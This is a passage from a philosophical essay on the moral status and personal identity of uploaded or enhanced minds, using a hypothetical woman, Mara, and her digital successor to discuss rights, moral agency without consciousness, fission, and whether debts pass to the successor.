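3. Therefore, some possible AIs deserve a degree of moral consideration similar to that of human beings.

Denying step 1, they say, would make ethics implausibly arbitrary. Under step 1, anyone who wants to treat the successor worse than Mara must identify a difference between them and explain why it matters. Step 2 is compatible with many views about which differences are relevant. A follower of Kant would look for rational capacities, and a utilitarian for the capacity for pleasure and pain. Step 2 is also modest, because a single possible AI is enough to make it true, and that AI could be an artificially grown brain. But the conclusion covers Mara's successor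 only if a program on an ordinary computer can feel as she did.

Schwitzgebel and Garza think that only psychological and social properties bear directly on moral status, with social properties including relationships such as parenthood and citizenship. Their main reason is that no influential modern secular theory allows two beings to differ in moral status if they match in every psychological and social respect. They also appeal to science fiction, which they think invites thoughtful readers to care about how strange beings think and feel rather than what they are made of. This second reason is weaker, as they partly acknowledge. Schwitzgebel recalls finding ASIMO, a small Honda robot, so cute that he would have been reluctant to shoot it, though he thought it no more conscious than a laptop. They also warn that human moral intuition developed without artificial minds around and may go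 badly wrong about them.

Schwitzgebel and Garza add an argument that fits the gradual variant of Mara's case. Nobody loses rights by getting an artificial limb. Likewise, replacing a small part of a person's brain should not affect her rights if the new part contributes identically to her psychology and doesn't change her relationships. Surgeons could repeat the operation until nothing natural remained, and the result would be an artificial being with the rights of a human. Chalmers used replacement to argue that consciousness would survive, but they assume it does and ask only about rights.

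Someone who thinks human tissue matters in itself could reply that Mara's rights weaken slightly with each operation, or that it becomes indeterminate whether she has them. This view is consistent, but it implies that at 60 she would have fewer rights than if she had kept her old brain, even though she would have the same fears, plans and brother. Her doctors would have to tell her that she had lost rights through operations that made no difference to her life.

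Schwitzgebel and Garza consider several differences that might justify treating artificial beings worse than humans. One is psychological, since such beings might necessarily lack consciousness, free will or insight. They reply that nobody has shown this to be true of every possible artificial being.

Another is species. They imagine a society in which some members have artificial brains without themselves or their friends knowing it. They say it would be "a cruel moral mistake" to demote these people when this was discovered. The case is effective because the discovery changes nothing about how anyone has lived. It does not apply to people who would favour humans out of loyalty to their own species, since one can be loyal to one's own side without thinking that outsiders have a lower status.

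A third difference is that software can be copied. If a backup exists, destroying the successor may seem less serious than killing a human. Schwitzgebel and Garza answer that some artificial beings could be as unique and fragile as people. This defends step 2 but does not help Mara's successor, which is easy to copy. They also discuss beings that can be copied. If someone splits into five almost identical people and one of them dies ten minutes later, this seems less of a tragedy than the death of a person who never split. But an artificial twin with a thousand years ahead of her arguably loses more by dying than a woman of 80 with ten years left. Copying therefore seems to affect how bad a particular death is, but it does not justify valuing the successor's life less in general or ever letting anyone torture it.

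The last difference is dependence on a maker. Schwitzgebel and Garza describe a robot that costs 1,000 dollars to build and ten dollars a month to maintain. After two years, its owner would rather spend the ten dollars on a magazine and tells the robot it should be grateful for the time it has had. They compare this to a couple who painlessly kill their son on his ninth birthday to afford a boat. The son had eight happy years, and the couple would never have had him if they had known they would have to support him until he was 18, but neither fact excuses them. In Schwitzgebel and Garza's view, making a being with human-like feelings and expectations creates responsibilities much like a parent's, so its makers owe it more than they owe a human stranger.

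They therefore accept the substrate principle but "possibly not" the ontogeny principle, depending on how one interprets it. Their disagreement with Bostrom and Yudkowsky is smaller than it looks. Bostrom and Yudkowsky also allow that makers can have special duties, just as parents have duties to their own child that they would not have to an identical child of someone else, but they do not count these duties as part of the child's status. On either account, a being that was made keeps all its other claims and gains additional ones on its makers. If the successor is Mara, the laboratory's duties to it are roughly those of surgeons to a patient. If it is someone new, the laboratory is more like a parent, and may not delete it just because electricity costs have risen.

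### Human nature and dignity

Some philosophers hold that being human is itself a morally relevant difference. In *Ageless Bodies, Happy Souls* (2003), the physician and bioethicist Leon Kass argued that each kind of living thing has its own given nature. He thought that turning a man into a cockroach would dehumanise him, and that turning him into something more than a man might do so too. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), Francis Fukuyama based equal dignity on what he called Factor X, the essential human quality that remains when a person's accidental traits are set aside. He identified it with the way reason, language and feeling come together in a whole human being, rather than with any one of them alone, and held that it depends on the genetic endowment of the species.

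An advantage of these views is that a shared human nature would explain why people who differ enormously in intelligence and sensitivity still have equal basic rights, as most of us think they do. Theories that base status on capacities cannot easily explain why newborn babies and people with severe cognitive disabilities have those rights, since some of them reason less well than some animals. Fukuyama also gives a reason for caution about the engineers' work. If what matters is a balance of reason and emotion that nobody fully understands, enlarging one part might unintentionally destroy something valuable.

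On Fukuyama's account, the emulation seems to lack the basis of human dignity because it has no genes. The biologically enhanced Mara is harder to classify because she is still a living organism with human parents, but her intellect is far from typical of the species.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky mention another way to include babies: a being has status if it belongs to a kind whose members normally have sentience or sapience. If premise 1 is true, this would not exclude the emulation, because emulations of adult humans normally have both. To exclude it, one would have to say that the kind that matters is the biological species, whatever its members can normally do. But then it is unclear why belonging to that species should confer status when belonging to other kinds does not.

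Bostrom replied to Kass in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) by distinguishing dignity as moral status, which entitles someone to basic respect, from dignity as a quality, a kind of worthiness or nobility that people have in different degrees. Kass's remark about the cockroach seems to be mainly about the second. Enlargement might make Mara shallow or grotesque, but people do not lose their right not to be tortured by becoming shallow. Kass's argument could give her a good reason to refuse the procedure but have little bearing on how we should treat her if she accepts.

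Bostrom also objected to treating what nature gives us as a standard. Nature has given humans cancer and dementia, and human nature includes a capacity for murder and cruelty. He added that modern people might already look posthuman to a hunter-gatherer, and that their extra powers have not taken away their moral status. This last point is less effective against Fukuyama, because a hunter-gatherer and a modern city-dweller have nearly the same genes and much the same emotions. We can therefore learn little from the change between them about replacing a brain with a program.

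Fukuyama's account has a different problem. Suppose intelligent aliens arrived who loved their children and dreaded death. If Factor X were necessary for full moral status, we would have to treat their lives as less important than ours just because they had no human genes. Schwitzgebel and Garza think it would obviously be grossly wrong to torture or kill such a being without a very compelling reason, and few defenders of human dignity would want to disagree.

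One can hold that being human is enough for full moral status but not necessary for it. A newborn then has full status because it is human, and the successor can have it because of what it thinks and feels. This compromise requires changing premise 2, because biological origin would now matter in some cases, such as that of a human who will never be able to reason. But the argument needs only the narrower claim that a being with the mental capacities of a human adult does not have a lower status because of its material or origin. The advantages of the human-nature view are not a reason to reject this claim.

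### Four combinations of consciousness and agency

The discussion so far has assumed that the successor is conscious. If it is not, it may have duties without having rights, because it might be able to act on moral reasons without being able to feel.

| | Moral agent | Not a moral agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Conscious** | Theo | A newborn baby |
| **Not conscious** | Perhaps a successor that reasons but feels nothing | A bridge |

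A faulty upload might leave the successor like the baby, able to suffer but unable to understand what a promise is. People would then owe it care, and Theo could not blame it for failing to ring.

Consciousness alone may not be enough for moral status. *The moral ambiguity of the AI consciousness debate* points out that standard accounts of the status of sentient beings presuppose valenced experience, meaning experience that feels good or bad. A successor that saw colours but found nothing pleasant or unpleasant would therefore be a doubtful case.

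The disputed case is a successor that remembers the loan, understands arguments about fairness and feels nothing.

### Whether an unconscious successor could owe anything

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that a being without experiences could not be a moral agent. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary being that is physically identical to a person but has no experiences. A moral zombie behaves exactly as a moral agent does, giving to charity or betraying friends, without feeling empathy or guilt. Véliz accepts that we can conceive of such a creature but denies that we can coherently conceive of it as a moral agent.

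Véliz argues that moral agents act for moral reasons, and that grasping these reasons requires some experience of pleasure and pain. Suppose someone asks a moral zombie to get off her foot because it hurts. If the zombie has never felt pain, Véliz doubts that it is responding to that reason when it steps away. Nothing matters to such a being, she argues, so its values are only "items on a list". She cites psychopaths as evidence that intelligence is not enough, since many reason well but feel no remorse and, in her view, cannot appreciate morality.

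Some of what Véliz says about present algorithms does not apply to the successor. She notes that a killer robot can neither believe in nor question the purpose its makers gave it, but the successor could question its purposes as well as Mara could. She also worries that blaming machines would let their designers escape responsibility. This is a good reason to be careful about whom we blame, but it does not show that machines cannot be responsible. Nobody designed the character that the successor inherited from Mara, though the engineers might share the blame for what they later did to it.

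In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) answers Véliz by examining the capacities that moral agency requires. The first is intentional action, which requires beliefs, desires and intentions. Believing that Switzerland is a country need not feel like anything, and Semler argues that desires and intentions need not involve feeling either. A moral agent also needs moral concepts. An unconscious agent would not know what pain feels like, but it could know that people want to avoid pain and that causing it is bad. If the agent believes that helping a stranger is right, wants to do what is right and therefore helps, it has acted for a moral reason. Finally, moral understanding largely consists of following and giving explanations of why something is wrong, and applying them to new cases, none of which seems to require conscious experience.

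Semler also disputes the evidence from psychopaths. She argues that they may be moral agents who behave badly, and that if they are not agents, the cause could be poor rational self-control rather than a lack of feeling. She answers the claim that an agent needs at least some experience of pain by observing that people understand why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, although they cannot imagine what its suffering is like.

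The octopus example does not fully settle the question, because the people in it have all felt pain themselves. Semler concedes that her examples involve conscious people, and that her claim is partly speculative because no unconscious being with moral understanding exists. She concludes that defenders of the consciousness requirement must now explain why consciousness is required. Her argument also assumes that an unconscious system can have beliefs, which Searle would deny.

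Mara's successor is a better candidate than the newly built mind. If Theo says that a remark hurt him, the successor's response depends on structures that developed over the 52 years in which Mara was hurt and hurt others. It has never felt pain, but it has whatever lasting effects pain had on her brain. Véliz could reply that this is only a record of someone else's knowledge. Even so, the successor would understand far more about pain than a list of rules could contain.

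*Artificial agency consciousness and the criteria for moral agency* treats accountability as part of the concept of a moral duty, so whoever has a duty is accountable for meeting it. Véliz argues that locking up a robot would not really punish it, because it feels nothing and values nothing. But Theo mainly wants his money back. Semler imagines a zombie that has harmed someone, can explain why this was wrong and offers to compensate the victim. The successor could do all this for Theo, and a court could take the money from its account if it refused. So it is fairly plausible that an unconscious successor could have a duty to repay. It is much less plausible that it could deserve to suffer for not repaying, or that its apology could express remorse.

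### Whether an unconscious successor could be wronged

If Semler is right, and only beings with experiences can have moral claims, there could be moral agents that are not moral patients. Semler and *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship* (2025) both raise this possibility. In *Moral Agents Unlike Us (Extended Abstract)* (Semler, 2025), she argues that such machines' lack of consciousness is a reason to require humans to make certain decisions, even if the machines are moral agents. Bostrom and Yudkowsky leave open whether a "sapient zombie" would have any moral status, and note that the question has received little attention because people usually assume that every person is sentient.

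Others think agency could be enough for moral status. Shulman and Bostrom cite Shelly Kagan as having discussed moral status in AI that has agency but is not conscious. Delon, in *Agential value*, develops Kagan's suggestion and treats agency as a source of welfare and moral status that is sufficient without sentience. Antill (2024), in *Robots and reactive attitudes*, argues instead that a sophisticated machine without consciousness might still be an appropriate object of love, and therefore of moral concern.

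Suppose the laboratory decides to delete the unconscious successor while it is halfway through writing a history of Mara's family, and the successor asks the laboratory to wait until it has finished. On Delon's view, deletion could be bad for the successor because it would frustrate what the successor is trying to do. Ordinary morality offers some support for this, since many people think that breaking a promise to a dead woman wrongs her even though she will never feel it. But she once cared about the promise, and the unconscious successor has never cared about anything in that sense. Delon's view also needs an account of how much agency is required, since a chess program pursues a goal and few people think they wrong it by closing it in the middle of a game.

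In *Animals and the Agency Account of Moral Status*, Wilcox (2020) holds that the capacity for intentional action is both necessary and sufficient for moral status, and suggests that the capacities required for agency also bring sentience. If he is right, a successor that really intends to finish its book can also feel, so the problem of the unconscious agent never arises. But anyone who thinks consciousness needs living tissue will reject the inference from agency to sentience.

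If that step fails and only beings with feelings have claims, the successor has duties to humans but is owed none in return. It must repay Theo the 40,000 dollars, but if the laboratory deletes it first, the laboratory wrongs only Theo, by taking away his chance of being repaid.

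## Whether the changed mind is the same person

Even if the successor is conscious and has all the general rights of a person, it might be someone other than Mara. Premise 3 is the claim that it is the same person, or is at least related to her in the way that matters. "The same person" here means numerically the same, one individual rather than two who are alike. Chalmers imagines a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of himself. If someone kills Chalmers and spares the duplicate, Chalmers is dead, even if nobody else can tell the difference. So a perfect reproduction of Mara's organisation does not by itself show that she has survived.

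A great difference does not show that Mara has died, either. If she came home from a war and Theo told his friends that she was a different person, he would mean that she had changed, and she could have changed only if she was still there. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity*, remarks like his take numerical identity for granted. What makes someone Mara is also different from how Theo could tell that she is Mara. Fingerprints can identify a burglar, but they don't make him that particular person. Similarly, the successor's knowledge of family secrets would normally convince Theo that she is Mara, but a new person built from the scan would know the same secrets.

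### Four accounts of survival

On a psychological-continuity view, a later being is Mara if it has inherited her mind in the right way. Most philosophers who have written about personal identity since the early twentieth century accept some version of this view. Memory alone cannot settle identity. Suppose that at 52 Mara remembers paying a library fine at 15, and that at 80 she remembers being 52 but not paying the fine. If memory settled identity, the girl would be the same person as the 52-year-old, and the 52-year-old would be the same person as the 80-year-old, but the girl would not be the same person as the 80-year-old. That is impossible, because if x is y and y is z, then x is z. Defenders therefore distinguish psychological connectedness, in which earlier mental states directly cause many of the later ones, from psychological continuity, which needs only a chain of such connections.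 They also count beliefs and preferences, not just memories, since nobody remembers anything from a dreamless sleep.

People who hold a psychological view of personal identity disagree about which causes of mental continuity count. If a machine copied someone's entire mental state into another brain, Sydney Shoemaker would say that the person had moved there, and Peter Unger would say that she had not. Uploading is much the same kind of transfer, so some people who hold this view would deny that Mara survives it.

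According to animalism, each of us is a biological organism and lasts as long as that organism does, with or without its memories. Olson argues in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism* that no scan could put an organism into a computer. Whether the scan destroys the organism or leaves it unharmed, the organism stays behind. One reason to accept animalism is that the animal in Mara's chair has a working brain and seems to think. If Mara is not that animal, two beings are thinking her thoughts, and it is hard to see how she could know which of them she is. The main objection to animalism concerns transplants. If surgeons moved Mara's brain into another woman's head, most people would expect Mara to wake up in the new body, but most animalists have to say that she stayed behind with an empty skull.

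Some philosophers hold instead that each of us is a brain, or part of one. This view fits the common intuition that a person goes with their transplanted brain, but it does not support the claim that a person survives uploading. Olson points out that a brain is a physical object like a kidney, and copying information from it does not move it anywhere.

The remaining possibility is that identity consists in some further fact beyond psychological or physical continuity. Traditionally this fact is the presence of the same soul, but Gäb (2023), in *Should You Upload Your Mind?*, proposes one that doesn't require a soul. He can imagine having a different body, character and past while still being himself, and he concludes that what he cares about is a "minimal self", the quality that makes an experience his. After an upload, the later experiences would either be his or not, but nobody knows what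 would determine this, and the upload would claim to be him in both cases. Gäb says he knows that his minimal self lasts from one day to the next because he keeps finding his experiences to be his. But an emulation that started up a minute ago would find the same about its own experiences, so this cannot show that either of them existed yesterday.

The accounts give these answers to the question of whether the resulting mind is Mara.

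| Variant | Psychological continuity | Animalism | Continuity of the brain | Soul or further fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive upload, then enlargement | Yes, if copying is the right kind of cause and the enlargement keeps the chain intact | No | No | Unknown |
| Gradual replacement in her head | Yes | Probably, with an artificial organ | Disputed | Unknown |
| Biological enhancement | Yes, unless the chain breaks | Yes | Yes | Probably, but nobody can check |
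| Second copy | Both emulations qualify equally, but they cannot both be her | Neither is | Neither is | At most one is |
| Newly built mind | No | No | No | No reason to think so |

Animalism can allow a person to survive the gradual replacement of her brain. Some animalists compare a brain transplant to a liver transplant, in which the patient gets a new organ. On that view, the woman with a silicon brain is the same animal she always was, whether the surgeons took 100 months or an afternoon. Animalists who think no organism can outlive its brain would disagree. If the technicians moved the processing to a computer outside her body, as in Olson's version of gradual uploading, the animal would again stay behind.

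The brain account gives a less clear answer for this variant. Ordinary metabolism replaces a brain's molecules without destroying it, but it is debatable whether the brain is still the same organ once chips have replaced all its cells.

### Two emulations from one scan

The second-copy case, in which there are two emulations, A and B, is the basis for an argument that an upload is never the original person, even when there is only one upload.

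1. If a single upload would be Mara, this is because her psychology has passed to it in the right way.
2. In the second-copy case, her psychology has passed to A and to B in exactly that way.
3. So if a single upload would be Mara, then A is Mara and B is Mara.
4. If A is Mara and B is Mara, then A is B.
5. A is not B.
6. So a single upload would not be Mara.

Step 4 is the rule about identity that ruled out the memory test. Step 5 seems undeniable, since the technicians could delete A while B was on the phone to Theo.

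The duplication problem can arise without computers. Surgeons sometimes remove one hemisphere of the brain to treat severe epilepsy, and the patient survives. On a psychological view, Mara would also survive if a surgeon destroyed one of her hemispheres and transplanted the other into an empty head. But if the surgeon transplanted each hemisphere into a different head, there would be two women with equal claims to be Mara. Philosophers call this fission, and it is as much a problem for the view that Mara is her brain as for the psychological view. Anyone who thinks a person could survive with half a brain therefore needs an answer to the duplication argument, whatever they think of uploading.

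### Ways out of the contradiction

The usual answer is a no-branching clause, which says that a later being is Mara only if it is psychologically continuous with her and nothing else existing at that time is. Step 3 is then false, because a single upload would be Mara, but if there were two uploads, neither would be.

The clause has strange consequences. If the laboratory starts A in March and B in June, Mara survives until June and then ceases to exist because of a program in another room that has no effect on A's thoughts. A painless scan of the living Mara would kill her if anyone ran it. Olson remarks that, for all he knows, Martians are scanning his brain and starting a copy at this moment, so he could cease to exist mid-sentence without anyone noticing. The clause also doesn't explain why a process that normally keeps a person alive should end her life when it happens twice. It is logically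 impossible for A and B both to be Mara, but that is no reason to think that either would have been Mara on its own.

On the more flexible closest-continuer theory, Mara survives as whichever later being is most closely related to her, within limits. If the scan leaves her alive, the woman in the old body is Mara and the emulation is someone new. If the scan destroys her brain, the emulation is Mara. This fits many people's reactions, but it does not settle the case of A and B, which are equally closely related to the original. It also makes the emulation's identity depend on whether a body elsewhere is still alive, which Chalmers expects some people to find unacceptable. Olson asks why bodily continuity should matter when there is a living body if Mara could survive without it when there is none.

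David Lewis proposed that fission separates two people who were there from the start, like two roads that share a stretch before they fork. On this view, Theo would always have had two sisters, who shared every moment of their lives until the laboratory started the emulations. A and B would never have been one person, so there is no contradiction. The proposal implies that the number of girls at Mara's tenth birthday party depended on what a laboratory did 42 years later. It also assumes that people have parts in time as well as in space, so that Mara's childhood is one part of her, and many philosophers reject that assumption.

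Defenders of branching identity think that Mara continues in both emulations. *Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness* applies this to a scan that leaves the original alive, and disputes the common assumption that the old stream of consciousness continues only in the old body. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) says that some defenders of the theory, including Michael Cerullo, believe each branch immediately becomes a distinct person whose termination would be a death. But if A and B are distinct people, they cannot both be numerically identical to Mara. Branching identity must therefore be some other relation, which one person can have to several later ones. It might still be the relation people hope for when they hope to survive, which is close to Parfit's view.

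### Whether identity is what matters

Parfit accepted that Mara would be neither A nor B but denied that this was bad for her. If only one hemisphere survives, Mara has everything she could want from survival, and saving the other as well takes nothing away from the person who has the first. Yet if both are saved, the no-branching view implies that Mara no longer exists. Parfit concluded that she can have what matters in survival without identity. For him, what matters is psychological connectedness and continuity, which he called relation R. Unlike identity, it can hold between Mara and two different people. People's likely choices give his view some support, since few patients would ask the surgeon to destroy one healthy hemisphere just to be identical to whoever received the other.

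If Parfit is right, premise 3 can be true even if the successor is not Mara, as long as it has relation R to her. He also thought that any cause of relation R would do, so a scan would serve as well as a living brain.

Olson tests whether uploading preserves what matters by imagining kidnappers who will scan his brain harmlessly and run the result on a computer. They will then torture either the man in his body or the person in the machine, and they let him choose. If uploading preserves what matters, he should not care which he chooses. But he says that even if he were completely selfish, he would much rather they tortured the person in the machine. Most readers would probably make the same choice. Olson admits that his reaction might be mistaken, and a follower of Parfit could attribute it to habit, since until now a person's future pain has always been in that person's own body.

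Parfit's followers have to accept that the machine's pain should concern Olson as much as his own, even though his case differs from Mara's, whose upload leaves nobody behind in the old body. Parfit's argument assumes that the importance of one person's relation to another cannot depend on whether a third person exists. Without that assumption, saving the second hemisphere might deprive Mara of something after all.

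*The personal identity dilemma for transhumanism* presents a related difficulty for people who hope to become posthuman. If they adopt a revisionary view of identity, they have to explain why anyone should want to survive in that sense. If they keep the intuitive view, they have to explain how survival is possible at all.

### Uploading at once and uploading slowly

Chalmers gives one argument against surviving a destructive upload and one for it. The pessimistic argument begins with BioDave and DigiDave.

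1. When the upload leaves the brain intact, DigiDave is not Dave.
2. If DigiDave is not Dave in that case, DigiDave is not Dave when the upload destroys the brain.
3. So when the upload destroys the brain, DigiDave is not Dave.

Step 2 rests on the idea that destroying a brain cannot turn a program into someone it would not otherwise have been. A closest-continuer theorist rejects this step. Rejecting step 1 is harder, because BioDave is at least as good a candidate for being Dave as the upload is. If both were Dave, they would have to be one being despite having different experiences. Chalmers thinks an optimist should treat the case as fission and say that Dave survives as both in Parfit's sense.

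The optimistic argument starts from gradual replacement. It is hard to believe that replacing 1 per cent of Mara's brain would end her life. If someone objects that one of the hundred operations is fatal, Chalmers makes the steps smaller, until replacing a single neuron would have to kill her. Neurons die every day, so if losing one could be fatal, people might be dying without knowing it. If each month's patient is identical to the last, the patient of month 100 is Mara. The same rule about identity that created a problem for A and B supports her survival here.

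Chalmers strengthens the case by supposing that she is awake throughout. If her consciousness continues from each moment to the next, it forms a single stream through the whole process, which he considers very strong grounds for saying that the same person survives. This assumes that silicon can sustain experience, as the fading qualia argument was meant to show. He then shortens the procedure from years to hours, minutes and seconds. None of these changes seems to matter, so he asks why replacing the whole brain at once should be any different.

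A critic could argue that survival comes in degrees and that Mara dies a little each month. Chalmers replies that the ordinary replacement of matter in our brains might then be killing us gradually too. This reply is weaker against someone who thinks a person is a living brain, because ordinary metabolism adds new molecules to living tissue, whereas the surgeons remove the tissue.

The step from a few seconds to an instant is more doubtful. Chalmers suggests that a pessimist should say the intermediate stages carry the person from one system to the next. If shipwrights replace a ship's planks one by one, we naturally call the result the same ship, but a duplicate built from scratch is arguably a new one. In gradual replacement, each chip joins Mara's brain while it is still working. In the main case, the program starts only after her brain is gone, so there is never a partly uploaded Mara.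 The optimistic argument is therefore much stronger for the gradual variant than for the successor.

Chalmers, similarly, is reasonably confident that a person would survive gradual uploading. He is inclined to be optimistic about destructive uploading too, but would hesitate before undergoing it. Olson doubts that anyone thinks a person could survive gradual uploading but not sudden uploading, because he cannot see what would explain the difference. But his own view of people might explain it, at least when the chips go into the person's head. He holds that people are material things, and that a material thing can exchange all its matter over time but never all at once.

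### Whether a person is a pattern

Many supporters of uploading deny that a person is a material thing. Ray Kurzweil compares himself to the pattern that water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream, which can last for years even though the water changes every millisecond. In *Future Minds*, Schneider (2008) discusses this view under Kurzweil's name for it, patternism. On this view, Mara's essence is the computation her brain performs, including the way her senses, attention, memories and reasoning fit together. She remains the same person when her material changes, as long as this configuration survives.

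Schneider objects that having Mara's pattern cannot be enough to be Mara. Suppose Mara has a fatal tumour, and the laboratory scans her without harming her and starts an emulation. The pattern now exists in a healthy machine, but Mara is still in bed with the tumour. A patternist could add that the pattern must follow a continuous path through space and time, as ordinary objects do. That would exclude the emulation in this case, but it would also exclude the successor, which began as a stored record of a brain that no longer existed. Schneider and Joseph Corabi have also argued that uploading would leave a gap in a person's existence, and that no material thing can have such a gap. Olson, who also rejects uploading, says he cannot understand their argument for this.

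Olson himself objects that patterns are the wrong kind of thing to be people. Many objects can share one pattern, as every copy of *Moby-Dick* has the same arrangement of words. If Mara were a pattern, A and B would be one person in two machines, and the duplication argument would fail at step 5. But patterns do not change. When someone moves a square of chairs into a circle, the chairs take on a different pattern, and the square itself does not become round. Mara does change, as when she falls asleep or changes her mind. She could be a particular instance of a pattern, but so is every other object, and this does not explain how she could get into a computer.

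Other writers accept the comparison with books. Goldwater, in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, argues that uploading is possible only if a mind is an abstract object, which could have as many instances as a book has copies. He adds that the leading theories of personal identity assume that a mind is not abstract. *Branching Is Not a Bug; It's a Feature* also allows one person to branch, by distinguishing a type from its tokens. Neither proposal makes it easy to say what happens to Mara when the technicians delete A. If minds are like books, deleting A is like burning one copy of a novel that survives in others, but A could have been afraid of dying.

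A patternist also has trouble distinguishing a person from a replica. Olson imagines that two societies own the same scan of Ludwig Wittgenstein's brain, made shortly before he died. The British society wants to question a replica, because its members think the man himself has suffered enough. The Austrian society wants to bring Wittgenstein back to life to attract visitors. If having the right pattern is enough to be Wittgenstein, both societies must carry out the same procedure, and nothing could make one result the man and the other a copy. A follower of Parfit can accept this and say that the distinction the British society cares about does not matter.

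### What philosophers and brain preservers think

Philosophers are divided on what makes someone the same person over time. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 professionals in which 34 per cent accepted or leaned towards a psychological view of identity, 17 per cent a biological view and 12 per cent a further-fact view. The survey also asked about a teletransporter that rebuilds the traveller from new matter, though not about uploading. The view that the traveller survives was favoured by 38 per cent, and the view that the traveller dies by 31 per cent. Even among those with a psychological view of identity, 22 per cent favoured death. In a later survey cited by McKenzie and colleagues, more favoured death (40.1 per cent) than survival (35.2 per cent).

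McKenzie and colleagues surveyed people who work on biostasis, the preservation of human bodies or brains in the hope of later revival. They invited 46 people and received 22 replies between April and June 2025. They asked respondents to imagine the best possible emulation of themselves, or of someone they knew who had signed up for preservation, and say whether it would be a revival with continuity of experience.

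| Answer | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Mostly or fully expect that it would be | 13 (59%) |
| Lean towards yes | 3 (14%) |
| Unsure | 1 (5%) |
| Lean towards no | 1 (5%) |
| Mostly or fully expect that it would not be | 4 (18%) |

In total, 73 per cent at least leaned towards revival and 23 per cent leaned against it. The sample is tiny and came from the researchers' own networks and the speakers at a biostasis conference. McKenzie and colleagues warn that practitioners are probably more optimistic about the field than other scientists, and say that "mostly" and "fully" should have been separate answers. Knowing how to preserve a brain also does not make someone an authority on personal identity. The figures are most useful as evidence of disagreement, since almost a quarter of a group with strong reasons to hope for revival doubted that emulation would provide it.

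One respondent observed that a faithful emulation of an uploading enthusiast would stay enthusiastic, while one of a sceptic would be upset to learn what it was running on. If Theo asked the successor whether it was Mara, he would therefore learn mainly what Mara had thought about uploading.

### Enhancement without a change of material

The biologically enhanced Mara keeps her living body and brain, so on animalism and the brain account she survives, however much her mind changes. Nicholas Agar nevertheless argues that radical enhancement could threaten her identity. Brennan (2023) explains in *Weak transhumanism* that Agar calls an improvement moderate if it stays within or just beyond what is currently possible for human beings, and radical if it goes far beyond that. Agar thinks radical enhancement would transform what a person values. Mara would come to find her old experiences and achievements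 boring and irrelevant, and would forget them more easily because they would seem so insignificant. In Brennan's summary, this break would effectively kill off her past selves.

Agar's description shows that Mara might have little reason to want the treatment, but it does not clearly show that she would cease to exist, since she can find her own past boring only if it is still hers. Brennan mentions patients who receive deep brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes treat conditions such as Parkinson's disease. Some develop new dispositions and wonder whether a trait belongs to them or to the device. This can be very distressing, but the distress makes sense only because they are the people who had the operation. Agar's claim is more convincing as a claim about psychological connectedness, that so little of the old mind might shape the new one that hardly any of what matters would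 remain.

A common reply is that a person's identity could survive a radical change if it were made in many moderate steps, even if making it all at once would destroy that identity. Chalmers thinks it reasonable to say that a person survives even a complete overhaul of her cognitive system if it happens one component at a time and each stage is reasonably continuous with the one before. If Mara's doctors enhanced her slowly over 30 years, she could get used to each new ability and keep most of her projects and attachments from one year to the next.

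Such steps preserve psychological continuity, but they might not preserve connectedness. The woman of 80 is continuous with the girl who paid the library fine, though she remembers nothing about it, and the fully enhanced Mara might have as little direct connection with the woman of 52. She survives if survival requires only a chain of connections, but if it requires direct ones, or if those are what matter, slow enhancement only delays the loss. Growing up counts against the stricter requirement, since we think people survive early childhood even though adults remember almost nothing from before the age of three.

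Brennan replies to Agar differently, by imagining a society that makes moderate improvements generation after generation, until its members have powers that would seem radical to an unenhanced human. No individual changes more than moderately from a baseline measured at age two or later. The remaining improvements come before birth or in early childhood, when there is little identity to lose. Spreading the radical change over many lives protects each person's identity. This reply would not help Mara, because it implies that a woman of 52 should stop at moderate enhancement, as Agar recommends.

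The loss of connections is more pressing because the successor runs so fast. After one calendar year at full speed, it has lived a thousand subjective years since the upload. With a human memory, it would have forgotten nearly all of Mara's life. With the memory the engineers gave it, it might remember the day Theo lent her the money better than he does, but if Agar is right, the recollection would probably bore it.

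## Which promises, debts and rights pass to the successor

Philosophers disagree about whether the successor is Mara, so it matters how many of her particular rights and duties depend on the answer. People often assume that they all do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* (2005), it seems we can justifiably hold someone responsible for a past action only if she is the person who performed it. Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) quotes the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid, who called identity "the foundation of all rights and obligations, and of all accountableness".

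Reid was criticising John Locke, who had connected identity with responsibility in a different way. In *Works of Locke* (1823 edition), Locke called "person" a forensic term, one we use to assign responsibility. A person in this sense can answer for what she did and has reason to care about what will happen to her. Locke thought that consciousness makes someone the same person over time, and Parfit reports his view that people who have forgotten their crimes deserve no punishment for them. Few philosophers now accept that, but Locke's idea of what the word is for suggests that we can ask who should answer for Mara's acts without first settling what kind of thing she was.

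### Owning an act without having performed it

David Shoemaker (2016), in *The Stony Metaphysical Heart of Animalism*, denies that responsibility requires identity. He accepts that people are responsible only for their own actions, but argues that an action can be someone's own even if another individual performed it. If he orders his children to run around your house breaking valuables, he owns the breakages even though he broke nothing himself. If he does something and then divides into two people, both can own what he did, even though they cannot both be him.

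On Shoemaker's account, someone owns a past action roughly if the values and concerns that produced it survive in her. This differs from psychological continuity. If a man's values gradually become radically different and later return to what they were, his mental states form an unbroken chain, but Shoemaker thinks he does not own what he did in between. A blow to the head might break the chain but leave intact the few values behind an earlier act, which the victim would still own.

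Other concerns depend on other relations. Shoemaker thinks a person can properly anticipate a future experience if it belongs to a suitably connected stream of awareness. How families and institutions treat someone often depends on her body. If a brain injury causes a radical break in a woman's psychology, she still owns her car and is still her husband's wife and her parents' daughter. Shoemaker had already argued in *Personal Identity and Practical Concerns* (2007) that such concerns may each relate to identity in a different way. Gurba (2023), in *Can Views on Personal Identity Be Neutral about Ethics?*, replies that any view of our identity over time has ethical implications. That may be true, but a view can have some ethical implications without settling every question about who owes what.

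Even Olson, who denies that anyone could survive uploading, accepts that one being might be accountable for what another did. Shoemaker describes Olson's case of a prince who dies during surgery. Technicians build a replica of him and put his preserved cerebrum into its head. Olson thinks the prince is dead, but that it could be appropriate to hold the replica accountable for his actions because accountability seems to depend on psychological continuity. Unlike an upload, the replica has part of the prince's own brain, but if accountability depends on psychological continuity, a scan might provide that too.

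### One loan and two debtors

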